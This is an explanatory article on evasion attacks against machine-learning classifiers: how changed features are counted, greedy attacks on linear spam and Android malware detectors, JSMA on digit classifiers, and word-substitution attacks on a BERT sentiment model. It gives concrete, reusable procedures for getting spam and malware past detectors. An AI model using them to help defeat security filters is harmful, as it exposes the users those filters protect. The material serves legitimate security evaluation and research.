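# Counting changed features in evasion attacks: greedy feature modification and the measurement of attack cost

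## What does it mean to count the features an evasion attack changes?

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained classifier misclassifies it, without changing the classifier. For example, a spammer might write "che4p" for "cheap" to get past a filter, or a malware author might add harmless objects to an infected PDF until a scanner passes the file. Tampering with the examples from which a classifier learns is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. One long-used measure of an evasion attack is its feature count, the number of the input's features that differ before and after the attack. A count of three is often worse for the classifier than a count of three hundred, but the number means little without knowing which changes the attacker could make, what the attacker knew about the classifier, and whether changing fewer features would also have worked.

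### A spam filter with six words

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, here spam and legitimate mail, using numbers fitted to labelled examples during training. It works on features of the email rather than the email itself. In the simplest spam filters, each feature is 1 if a certain word occurs in the message and 0 if it doesn't. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) notes that these simple filters have proved highly accurate, and that several real filters, including SpamAssassin and SpamBayes, use this representation. A working filter has hundreds to hundreds of thousands of features, but six are enough to show the arithmetic.

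| Word | Weight | In the spam email? | Gain from changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +2.0 | yes | 2.0 |
| winner | +1.5 | yes | 1.5 |
| cheap | +1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| thesis | −2.5 | no | 2.5 |
| meeting | −0.9 | no | 0.9 |
| attached | −0.6 | no | 0.6 |

The filter scores a message by adding up the weights of the words that occur in it and subtracting 1. This score is the decision function, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the list of 0s and 1s, $w$ is the list of weights and $b = -1$. The filter blocks messages that score zero or above and delivers the rest. An email with "free", "winner" and "cheap" and none of the other three words scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 1.0 − 1 = 3.5, so the filter blocks it.

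The last column of the table gives each word's gain, which is how far one change to that word moves the score towards delivery. Deleting "free" lowers the score by 2.0, and inserting "thesis" lowers it by 2.5. The gains come from the gradient of the decision function, which lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises. For a filter that only adds up weights, the gradient is $w$ for every email. For a neural network or any other nonlinear classifier, the gradient varies with the input. It also gives only an estimate of the gain for these classifiers, because it describes the effect of a very small step, while a yes/no feature can only jump between 0 and 1.

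To get the email delivered, the spammer needs a total gain of more than 3.5. No single change is enough, since the largest gain from one change is 2.5. Inserting "thesis" and deleting "free" gives 4.5 and brings the score to −1.0, so the minimum feature count for this email is two. If the spammer can only add words, the minimum rises to three, because "thesis" and "meeting" together give only 3.4.

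### The fewest changes, or the lowest score within a limit

That calculation started from one email and looked for the smallest change that flips the decision. As Zhang and colleagues write it, with $c$ for the distance between the altered input $x'$ and the original $x$, the problem is

$$\min_{x'} \; c(x', x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') < 0.$$

With yes/no features, $c$ is usually the Hamming distance, which is the number of features changed. Researchers have used the average of this minimum over all malicious inputs, called "hardness of evasion", to measure a classifier's security.

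A tester can also fix the size of the change in advance and see how much damage it does. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, gave this version its general form. The attacker makes the score as low as possible without going further than $d_{\max}$ from the original:

$$\min_{x'} \; f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max}.$$

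The distance $d$ can be any measure that reflects the attacker's effort in the application. When $d$ is the number of changed features, $d_{\max}$ is a feature budget, usually written $k$. A security evaluation curve plots the share of malicious inputs in a test set that the classifier still detects when the attack is run with $k = 0, 1, 2$ and so on. The curve falls more gently for a more secure classifier.

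The two problems have closely related answers. Suppose five spam emails need at least 1, 2, 2, 3 and 6 feature changes to evade a filter, an average of 2.8. Three get through with a budget of two changes, four with a budget of three, and all five with a budget of six. If the attacker always finds the best changes, the curve of evasions against budget shows how many emails have a minimum at or below each budget, including the spread that is lost in the average.

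But an attacker looking for the fewest changes stops as soon as the score drops below zero, while one with a fixed budget keeps making changes until the budget runs out. Biggio and colleagues object that the defender can thwart the first attack by shifting the decision threshold slightly. In the six-word filter, the email with two changes scores −1.0, so a threshold of −1.5 would catch it. A spammer with a budget of three would also have deleted "winner", reached −2.5, and still got through. The margin matters even more when the attacker has only an approximation of the filter, because an email that barely passes the copy may well be caught by the original.

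Every count also depends on where the threshold is set. A filter's owner can make evasion harder by blocking more mail, including legitimate mail. Researchers therefore hold the false positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs blocked) constant when they compare classifiers. Zhang and colleagues held it at 1 per cent for spam, and Biggio and colleagues at 0.5 per cent for PDF files. Counts taken at different false positive rates are not comparable, even for the same filter.

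### Feature count, L1, L2 and L-infinity

A yes/no feature is either changed or not, but many features are numbers, and for those the size of each change also matters. For example, a malware detector might count how often each of four keywords occurs in a PDF file. If an attacker inserts the first keyword three times and the third keyword four times, the change vector is (3, 0, 4, 0). The table shows four common measures of this vector's size, and the last column gives the same measures for a spammer who inserts three words into the six-word example.

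| Measure | Calculation | Change (3, 0, 4, 0) | Three inserted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature count (L0) | number of entries that are not zero | 2 | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute sizes | 7 | 3 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 5 | 1.73 |
| L-infinity | largest absolute size | 4 | 1 |

L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. The feature count is called the "L0 norm", although it is not strictly a norm, because doubling every entry of the vector leaves the count unchanged. On yes/no features, L1 always equals the feature count, L2 is the square root of the count, and L-infinity is 1 however many words the spammer changes. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use L1 on their spam filter and read the result as a number of words.

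When features are tallies, the L1 distance and the number of changed features can differ, so a published figure is easy to misread. Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on a PDF detector of the kind just described, with about 100 keywords as features and a cap of 100 on each tally. They limited the total number of keywords added, which is an L1 budget. One target was a linear support vector machine, another classifier that adds up weighted features, and 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade it. Against such a classifier, the attack adds only the keyword with the most favourable weight until that keyword reaches its cap. Ten additions therefore give an L1 distance of ten but change only one feature, unless that keyword was already near its cap.

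### Permitted changes

The six-word example needed two changes when the spammer could delete words and three when he could not. Every count of changed features depends on the permitted changes, which are the rules for which features the attacker may alter, in which direction and how far. These rules come from the real object the features describe. A spammer can insert innocent words (0 becomes 1) or disguise suspicious ones (1 becomes 0), but the message must still sell something. In a PDF file, it is hard to remove an embedded object without corrupting the file but easy to add one by appending a new version of the document, so Biggio and colleagues allowed feature values only to increase.

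In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried three sets of rules on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. Their filter was naive Bayes, which weighs each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Without an attack, the filter missed 94, 124 or 165 of the spams, depending on how heavily they penalised blocking a legitimate message.

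- Under the "Add Words" rules, the attacker could insert up to 20 words that were not already in the message and could delete nothing. The filter then missed all 481 spams.
- Under "Add Length" the attacker paid by the character, up to 200 characters in all, and the filter missed 477.
- Under "Synonym" the attacker could only replace words by their synonyms from a lexical database, up to 20 replacements. The filter missed between 408 and 414.

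The synonym filter used a different representation, with one feature for each position in the text, so the last figure does not isolate the effect of the rules. The length budget measures length rather than the number of features, so one long word uses as much of it as several short ones. Still, "20 changes" clearly describes rather different attacks.

Attackers also don't edit features directly. They edit a file or email, and the classifier takes as input a vector of features computed from it. Researchers call the vectors the feature space and the files or emails the problem space. For a word filter, turning a feature change into an edit is easy, since the attacker changes a feature by typing or disguising a word. With other kinds of features, one edit can change several at once, or there may be no obvious way to build a file with the desired features. Biggio and colleagues give the example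 of n-gram features, which record short runs of consecutive symbols and are hard to map back to a file.

### What the attacker knows

Dalvi and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the filter completely, including its weights. This is the most pessimistic assumption for the defender, but it means the result reflects the classifier rather than the attacker's skill at learning about it. The assumption rarely holds, and Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. They studied an attacker who sees only the filter's decisions. This attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, sends variations to a test account, and notes which arrive. The attacker tries to get a message delivered with as few words added or disguised as possible. In the simplest version of their cost model, each of these words counts as one unit.

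The number of words an attacker must add to a spam message depends on what the attacker knows about the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, a companion paper from the same year, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, which also adds up word weights but fits them directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek then estimated how many added words would get half of the currently blocked spam through. An attacker with no access to the filter, who picked words that are common in news or other ordinary English and rare in spam, needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. An attacker who could send test messages through the filter needed 29 and 9.

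The better word lists were not free. They took about 62,000 test messages for naive Bayes and 69,000 for maximum entropy. A cheaper search, which kept the first helpful words it came across instead of the best ones, needed between 3,000 and 4,300 messages and produced counts of 59 and 20. Notice also that the ranking of the two filters reverses. Maximum entropy was the harder one to evade blind and much the easier one to evade with feedback, because it had more words with very large weights for an attacker to discover. Neither ranking is wrong, but they answer to different attackers. (The false positive rate was 10 per cent throughout. At 5 per cent, Lowd and Meek found the filters more vulnerable.)

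An attacker who has more than the target's answers but less than full knowledge of it can train a substitute model. She knows the features and the type of classifier, but not its fitted weights. She collects her own examples, preferably labels them with the target's answers, trains a copy, and attacks the copy in the hope that the altered inputs will also evade the original. Biggio and colleagues gave their attacker 100 PDF files, a fifth as many as the real detector was trained on. In the basic version of the attack, the altered files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than those of an attacker with full knowledge, so keeping the detector's weights secret gave it little protection.

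Full knowledge does not guarantee success either. In the same experiments, neural networks seemed at first to resist the attack far better than support vector machines. This was because the networks' scores were almost flat around many malicious files, so the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked much better. An attack may therefore fail within a budget because its search was poor, and when an attack succeeds, the number of features it changed is only an upper limit on the minimum needed.

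### From counted words to image noise

Counting changed features suited the researchers of 2004 and 2005 because their features were words and spammers edit messages word by word. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended Lowd and Meek's results from linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, to any classifier that splits the input space into two sets, at least one of which is convex (it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points). They worked with numerical features and mainly used a weighted L1 distance, which they considered a natural measure of edits to a spam message. Biggio and colleagues applied their gradient attack to images as well as PDFs. They altered a 784-pixel image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier classified it as a "7", and limited the total change in grey level, which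 is also an L1 distance.

Image research soon began measuring the size of a change instead of counting the changed features. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), Christian Szegedy and colleagues were the first to fool deep neural networks with changes to images that people cannot see. In one example, the network AlexNet labels a picture of a dog as an ostrich. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes their method as a search for the change with the smallest L2 length that makes the label wrong. This is the same minimum problem, with Euclidean length in place of a count. The later fast gradient sign method takes a single step along the gradient within a fixed limit on the norm.

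*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), the paper that introduced the fast gradient sign method, stresses that linear classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace connections between the earlier security research and the later work on images. The later work mainly changed what counted as a small change. A spammer cares how many words he has to alter, while the image researchers wanted an alteration nobody would notice, so the number of altered pixels hardly mattered as long as each changed very little. If an image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and every pixel shifts by 0.01, the change has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 length of 0.28, but its feature count is 784, the highest possible for an image of that size.

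## How does the greedy attack work on a linear classifier?

A greedy attack makes the most helpful change first, then the next most helpful, until the classifier's decision flips. On a linear classifier with yes/no features, an attacker who knows the weights only has to sort them and work down the list. This gives the smallest possible number of changes, provided that the changes don't affect one another. When features can take more than two values, sorting by weight can lead to more changes than necessary, so the attacker also has to account for how much each feature can change.

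### The sorted-weight procedure

*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) describes the greedy attack on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin checks an app, without running it, for a long list of text strings, such as permission names or web addresses. Each string is a yes/no feature, and a linear support vector machine labels the app malware if the app's score is zero or above.

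The permitted changes depend on whether a string comes from the app's manifest or its compiled code. The manifest is the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. An attacker can add permissions the app never uses, but she can't remove permissions the app needs without breaking it. In the compiled code, she can add strings by inserting code that never runs, and she can hide existing strings, for example by encrypting a web address and decrypting it while the app is running.

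With those rules in place, the attack goes as follows:

1. Sort the features by the absolute size of their weights, largest first.
2. Take the next feature on the list. If it is present, has a positive weight and may be removed, remove it.
3. If it is absent and has a negative weight, add it.
4. In any other case leave it alone.
5. Go back to step 2, unless the number of changes has reached the feature budget or the list has run out.

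This version stops only when it reaches the budget, because Demontis and colleagues wanted the lowest score that a given number of changes could produce. To get a greedy count, the attacker also checks the score after each change and stops if it has dropped below zero. Skipped features don't count towards the total.

Lowd and Meek used this method in 2005, before it was applied to Android, to find the fewest word changes that would get a message past their spam filters. They removed the words with the largest weights and added those with the most negative weights. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes the same method for a spammer who may insert or disguise up to a fixed number of words.

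Feature budgets are still used for Android malware. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes the winning entry in a malware-detection competition at a 2025 machine learning security conference. Each app in the competition was a list of 1,461,078 yes/no features, and the attacker could change at most $k$ of them. Sorting weights would not work against the winning entry because it passes each app through a sequence of neural networks and has no single list of weights.

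### A worked example with six features

An example classifier has six yes/no features and a constant of −0.5, and it flags an input when the score is zero or above. The input in this example has features 1, 3 and 5.

| Feature | Weight | Present? | Change that lowers the score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.0 | yes | remove | 2.0 |
| 2 | −1.5 | no | add | 1.5 |
| 3 | +1.2 | yes | remove | 1.2 |
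| 4 | −0.9 | no | add | 0.9 |
| 5 | +0.6 | yes | remove | 0.6 |
| 6 | +0.4 | no | none | – |

The score starts at 2.0 + 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 3.3. The features are already in order of absolute weight, so the attacker removes feature 1 and then adds feature 2, which brings the score to −0.2. Feature 6 doesn't help her, because it is absent and adding it would raise the score.

Tighter rules change the count, or make evasion impossible:

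| Permitted changes | Features changed, in order | Score | Greedy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any feature, either way | 1, 2 | 3.3 → 1.3 → −0.2 | 2 |
| Feature 1 cannot be removed | 2, 3, 4 | 3.3 → 1.8 → 0.6 → −0.3 | 3 |
| Additions only | 2, 4 | 3.3 → 1.8 → 0.9 | no flip |

In the last row, the attacker runs out of useful changes with the score still at 0.9. A tester can predict this by adding up the gains from all the permitted changes. If the total is no greater than the starting score, the input can't evade the classifier. Here the two additions lower the score by a total of 2.4, which is less than the starting score of 3.3. Leaving such inputs out when averaging greedy counts makes the classifier look easier to evade than it is, because the average then covers only the inputs that evaded it.

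Adding features is often enough to evade real detectors, which have far more features for the attacker to choose from. In *Adversarial Patterns*, Bhusal and Rastogi (2022) trained a linear support vector machine on permissions from Android app manifests and attacked it by adding one permission at a time. Adding twelve permissions halved its accuracy.

### Why no smaller set of changes can work

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* calls the solution "straightforward" and gives the argument in a few lines. A fuller version makes it easier to see what the argument relies on.

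Write $g_i$ for the gain from changing feature $i$. Removing a present feature lowers the score by $w_i$, and adding an absent one lowers it by $-w_i$. Both cases fit in one formula:

$$g_i = w_i\,(2x_i - 1).$$

A negative gain means that the change would raise the score. If the attacker changes a set $S$ of features, the new score is

$$f(x') = f(x) - \sum_{i \in S} g_i.$$

Lowd and Meek write the score in the same way, as a starting value plus a separate contribution from each changed feature.

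We list the permitted changes with positive gains in descending order, $g_{(1)} \ge g_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge g_{(m)}$, and write $G_k$ for the sum of the first $k$ gains. No set of $k$ changes can gain more than $G_k$. If a set leaves out one of the top $k$ changes, it must contain a change from further down the list or one with no positive gain, and replacing that change with the missing one never reduces the total. Repeating this step turns the set into the top $k$.

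The decision flips when the total gain exceeds $f(x)$. Suppose the greedy attack first reaches this point after $k$ changes. Then $G_{k-1}$ does not exceed $f(x)$, and since $G_{k-1}$ is the most that any $k-1$ changes can gain, no set of fewer than $k$ changes can flip the decision. The greedy count therefore equals the minimum feature count. If even $G_m$ does not exceed $f(x)$, no set of changes can flip the decision, because the remaining changes don't lower the score.

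The procedure sorts features by absolute weight instead of gain, but for yes/no features the order is the same, because a helpful change to feature $i$ gains exactly $|w_i|$ and the attacker skips changes that don't help. Ties don't affect the number of changes, but they mean that several different sets of changes may be equally small.

One run of the attack also gives the best result for every smaller budget, because the best three changes are the best two plus one more. A tester can sort the weights once, go through them once per input, and draw the whole security evaluation curve from the running totals of the score reductions. The same totals also work for other decision thresholds. In the six-feature example, they are 2.0, 3.5, 4.7, 5.6 and 6.2. With the threshold at 0, the attacker must lower the score by more than 3.3, which takes two changes. If the owner lowers the threshold to −1.0,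 the attacker must lower the score by more than 4.3, which takes three.

The largest weight also gives a quick lower bound on the number of changes. No single change lowers the score by more than that weight, so the count must be greater than the score divided by it. In the example, 3.3 / 2.0 = 1.65, so the attack needs at least two changes. Demontis and colleagues use a bound of this kind to motivate a classifier with capped weights.

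The proof assumes that the gains from individual changes add up, which isn't true for a classifier whose score depends on combinations of features. It also assumes that the attacker can make any permitted change without having to make another. This isn't always possible in real files. Demontis and colleagues point out that encrypting a suspicious function call to hide it may introduce other calls that look suspicious themselves.

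Suppose that removing feature 1 in the example forces feature 6 into the file. An attacker who follows the sorted weights changes features 1, 6, 2 and 3 before the score drops below zero, although changing features 2, 3 and 4 would have been enough.

### Attackers who do not know the weights

The procedure works with whatever weights the attacker has. Demontis and colleagues ran it with three sets, one for each level of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge uses the detector's own weights, and one with limited knowledge uses the weights of a substitute classifier. The third attacker, who doesn't train a classifier, gives each feature a weight equal to the share of malware that contains it minus the share of harmless apps that contains it. Using these weights makes her malware look more like an ordinary app.

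When the attacker has only estimated weights, the greedy attack finds the minimum number of changes for the estimated classifier, which may not be the minimum for the real one. Suppose the attacker on the six-feature classifier gets every weight right except the first, which she estimates as 1.0 instead of 2.0. She calculates a starting score of 2.3, and feature 1 drops to third place in her ranking. She adds feature 2, removes feature 3, calculates a score of −0.4 and stops. The real score is 0.6, so the classifier still flags the input. If she had also removed feature 1, she would have evaded the classifier with three changes, one more than the minimum.

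Lowd and Meek's attacker can only send test messages, and he doesn't estimate the filter's weights. He starts with a message that the filter delivers and undoes, one at a time, its differences from the spam he wants to send, keeping each reversal if the filter still delivers the message. When no single reversal works, he tries replacing two of the remaining differences with one new one. Each successful step reduces the number of differences by one.

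Lowd and Meek prove that the search ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Roughly, if another set of changes were less than half the size, its strongest change would have to outweigh the two weakest changes in the current message combined, so the search would have replaced those two with that one and continued.

They compared the search's results with the greedy count calculated from the filter's actual weights. For over half of the messages, the search's count was within 17 per cent of that minimum, and it never exceeded the minimum by more than 50 per cent. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker found no word that affected the decision, which were 16 per cent of runs against naive Bayes and 28 per cent against maximum entropy. The searches were also slow, with a median of about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker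 could try.

### Features with more than two values

A numerical feature can move by different amounts, and how far it can go matters as much as its weight. Let $r_i$ be the furthest that feature $i$ can move in the direction that lowers the score. For a positive weight that is the distance down to the lowest permitted value, and for a negative weight it is the distance up to the highest. The most the attacker can gain from the feature is

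$$g_i = |w_i|\, r_i.$$

The proof still holds with this gain in place of the old one, so changing features in order of gain still gives the minimum count. Changing them in order of weight alone, which for a linear classifier is the same as ranking by gradient, may take more changes.

For example, an attacker might need to lower the score by slightly more than 0.8 and have two features available to change. The first has a gradient of 3 and can move by 0.1, and the second has a gradient of 1 and can move by 1.

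| | Gradient | Range | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Feature B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

An attacker who ranks by gradient starts with A, moves it as far as it will go and gains only 0.3. She then has to change B as well, so her count is two. If she ranks by gain, she starts with B and changes only that feature. This problem doesn't arise with yes/no features, because any helpful change moves the feature by exactly 1, so the gain equals the absolute weight.

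An attacker who wants to minimize the total amount of change, the L1 distance, should rank features by gradient and change the steepest one as far as possible before moving to the next. In the example, this moves A by 0.1 and B by about 0.5, a total of 0.6, while the one-feature attack moves B by about 0.8. Biggio and colleagues used this method against linear PDF detectors, where the steepest feature was usually a keyword called /Linearized.

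Gradients also depend on the units of measurement. If a detector records file size in bytes instead of kilobytes, an equivalent classifier has a weight a thousand times smaller for that feature, and the feature's range is a thousand times larger. The feature then ranks lower by gradient, even though its gain and the changes available to the attacker stay the same.

For features that take only certain values, Zhang and colleagues pick those with the largest gradients, try changing each one, and keep the change that lowers the score most. Trying each change measures its effect directly, but the initial selection may miss a feature with a small gradient and a wide range.

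In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) adapted a greedy attack on neural networks that classify images to account for how far each pixel can change. They multiplied each pixel's gradient by the distance between the pixel's current value and its maximum, so if two pixels have equal gradients, the attack picks the one further from its maximum. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, this improved on a similar attack that ignored the distance. When any wrong label would do, they preferred the attack without it, mainly because it was simpler to implement.

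If feature values have no limits, the minimum number of changed features is uninformative, because changing any single feature with a non-zero weight by more than $f(x)/|w_i|$ can flip the decision. In the six-feature example, the attacker could change only feature 5, lowering it from 1 to just below −4.5. Word counts can't be negative, but without a rule that excludes negative values, the minimum is one for every flagged input on every linear classifier with at least one non-zero weight. Lowd and Meek reach a similar result when the attack cost is proportional to the amount of change, with a different rate for each feature. The lowest-cost evasion also changes a single feature, the one with the highest ratio of weight to cost. For numerical data, the number of changed features is therefore useful only if it comes with the range allowed for each feature.

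## How is the greedy attack carried over to neural networks?

On a linear classifier, the attacker only has to rank the features once. In a neural network, changing one feature can alter the gain from changing any other. The main greedy attacks on neural networks therefore recompute the gradient after each change and choose the next feature from the new ranking. This avoids some wasted changes, but the attack may still change more features than necessary.

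### Ranking once or after every change

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. One common kind, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Suppose a small malware detector contains one such unit and has the score

$$f = \max(0,\; 1.9 - 2a - 1.8b) + 0.5 - c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are yes/no features. The attacker's file has none of them, and she may add any of them. The score starts at 2.4, and the gradient is −2 for $a$, −1.8 for $b$ and −1 for $c$.

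| Ranking | Features added, in order | Score | Greedy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start | a, b, c | 2.4 → 0.5 → 0.5 → −0.5 | 3 |
| Again after each change | a, c | 2.4 → 0.5 → −0.5 | 2 |

Adding $a$ lowers the unit's total to −0.1, so the unit outputs 0 and adding $b$ can't lower the score further. An attacker who keeps to her first ranking adds $b$ anyway and wastes a change. If she recomputes the gradient, she finds that it is now 0 for $b$ and moves on to $c$.

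Re-ranking takes little computation for an attacker who knows the network's weights. One forward and backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, so an attack that changes 20 features needs about 20 passes instead of one. Re-ranking takes much more work for an attacker who can only run the classifier and must test the features one by one.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, attacked text classifiers by replacing words with similar ones and counted how many times the attacker had to run the model. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text if the attacker ranks the words once, and with the square of the length if she tests every word again after each replacement. One target was BERT, a language model that they had trained to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews. Testing every word again succeeded on 39.5 per cent of the reviews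 and took an average of 810 runs per review. Four methods that rank the words only once succeeded on 33.2 to 35.3 per cent, with averages of 55 to 259 runs. Replacing words in random order succeeded on 29.9 per cent.

Re-ranking wasn't always more successful. Under another set of rules for replacing words, the attack succeeded on 95.1 per cent of the Yelp reviews with one of the fixed rankings, against 93.2 per cent when it tested every word again. Yoo and colleagues recommend a fixed ranking for long texts or when time is short. They compared success rates, so their results are only indirect evidence of how many extra words a fixed ranking changes.

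### The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

The best-known greedy attack on neural networks is the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They tried it on a network that classifies images of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest output. The attacker chooses a wrong digit, the target class, and tries to make the network give that answer.

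A spammer only has to lower one score, but the attacker here has to raise the target class's output above nine others, so she needs to know how each pixel affects all ten outputs. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. It contains the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel, or 7,840 numbers for this network.

JSMA condenses the ten derivatives for each pixel into one number, the pixel's saliency. Write $F_j$ for the output for digit $j$, $t$ for the target class and $x_i$ for the brightness of pixel $i$. The saliency of pixel $i$ is

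$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \text{ or } \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0, \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The top line rules out a pixel if brightening it would lower the target's output or raise the total of the other nine outputs. Any other pixel has a high saliency when brightening it strongly raises the target's output and strongly lowers that total. Because the formula uses only the total, a pixel can have a high saliency even if brightening it raises the output for one of the other digits.

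In its basic form, the attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian for the image as it now stands.
2. Calculate the saliency of every pixel still in the search, and pick the highest.
3. Change that pixel's brightness by a fixed amount, $\theta$.
4. Remove the pixel from the search if its brightness is now 0 or 1.
5. Stop if the network gives the target answer, if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise go back to step 1.

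Papernot and colleagues call the cap the maximum distortion. It limits the percentage of pixels that the attack may change. They set $\theta$ to +1, which takes any pixel straight to full brightness, because smaller steps led to more changed pixels. With this setting, the attack changes each pixel at most once and never restores one that turns out to be unnecessary. An attacker can also darken pixels by setting $\theta$ to −1 and reversing both sign conditions.

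The two conditions are separate only because the attack uses the network's raw scores rather than its probabilities. Networks like this one usually end with a softmax step, which turns ten raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If one probability rises, the total of the other nine must fall by the same amount. With probabilities, any pixel that met one condition would also meet the other, and the saliency would be the square of the target's derivative. Raw scores have no fixed total, so a pixel can raise the target's score and the others' together. Papernot and colleagues used raw scores because the softmax step produces extreme derivatives that make the saliency less accurate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which also introduced a rival attack that minimizes the number of changed pixels, calls the raw-score version JSMA-Z and the probability version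 JSMA-F.

### Why JSMA changes pixels in pairs

Very few single pixels meet both conditions on the raw scores. In their experiments, Papernot and colleagues therefore searched for the best pair of pixels in each round. They added up the two pixels' derivatives and applied the conditions to the sums, so that one pixel could make up for a small fault in the other. Their example has these numbers:

| | Effect on the target's output | Effect on the other outputs in total | Meets both conditions? |
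|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 0.1 | no |
| Pixel 2 | −0.5 | −6 | no |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | yes |

Pixel 1 strongly raises the target output, but it fails because it also raises the other outputs very slightly. Pixel 2 strongly lowers the other outputs but slightly lowers the target too. Together they meet both conditions, raising the target and lowering the other outputs, with a saliency of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

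Searching for pairs takes more computation than searching for single pixels. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. Using pairs can also slightly raise the number of changed pixels, since the attack changes two pixels in the last round even if one would have been enough.

### Results on handwritten digits

In their main experiment, Papernot and colleagues attacked a network that classified 99.4 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. They took 30,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tried to make the network classify each one as each of the nine other digits, a total of 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5 per cent of the pixels. At two pixels per round, this allows 56 rounds, or 112 pixels.

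The attack reached the target in 97.10 per cent of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02 per cent of the pixels on average, or about 32 of the 784. The average over all attempts was higher, at 4.44 per cent, because it includes the failures, which reached the cap on changed pixels. Each attempt took less than a second. Papernot and colleagues chose the cap after trying several values and finding that a higher one hardly improved the success rate.

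The number of changes depended heavily on the original and target digits. Images were hard to turn into a 1 or a 7 and easy to turn into a 0, 8 or 9. The pairs of digits with the highest average counts also tended to have the lowest success rates, so neither figure alone measures how hard a pair is. Papernot and colleagues combined the two by running the attack with nine limits on the share of pixels it could change, from 0.3 to 38.3 per cent. For each pair, they added up the average distortion over the range of success rates and called the result its "hardness".

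They also tried darkening pixels instead of brightening them, in 9,000 attempts. Only 64.7 per cent succeeded, although the successes changed slightly fewer pixels, 3.62 per cent on average. That average leaves out the failures, which were more than a third of the attempts, so it doesn't make darkening the stronger attack. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. Another likely reason for the low success rate is that most of the image is background, which is already at 0 and can't get any darker.

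In a preliminary test of a defence, the network was retrained with 18,000 altered images added to its training set. The attack's success rate then fell by 7.2 per cent, and the average number of changed pixels rose by 37.5 per cent.

If people also read an altered 3 as an 8, the network's answer would hardly count as a mistake. Papernot and colleagues therefore recruited 349 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them whether an image was a digit and, if so, which one. For unaltered images, people said that 97.4 per cent were digits and named the right digit for 95.3 per cent. When up to 14.29 per cent of the pixels had changed, the figures were about 95 and 90 per cent. When more had changed, people named the right digit only 71 per cent of the time.

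The threshold of 14.29 per cent corresponds to 112 pixels, which was also the cap in the main experiment, so nearly all the successful images were still readable. But Papernot and colleagues go too far in concluding that people cannot perceive the changes. They did not ask participants whether an image looked altered, and 32 pixels at full brightness may be easy to see on a dark background.

### Dropping superfluous pixels

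JSMA never revisits its choices, so a pixel changed early may become unnecessary once later ones are changed. *GreedyFool* (2020), by Dong, Chen and colleagues, adds a second stage to deal with this.

In each round of the first stage, the attack computes the gradient of the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score, and selects the pixel with the largest gradient. When the limit on how much each pixel may change is low, it selects several pixels per round to save time. It then adjusts all the selected pixels, including those from earlier rounds, and stops when the network misclassifies the image. Another network can steer the attack away from places where a change would be easy to notice.

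The second stage starts with the pixel that has changed least and restores its original value. The attack then rescales the remaining changes and checks whether any rescaled version still fools the network. If one does, the pixel stays restored. If not, the attack marks the pixel as necessary and tries the next smallest change, until it has restored or marked every pixel.

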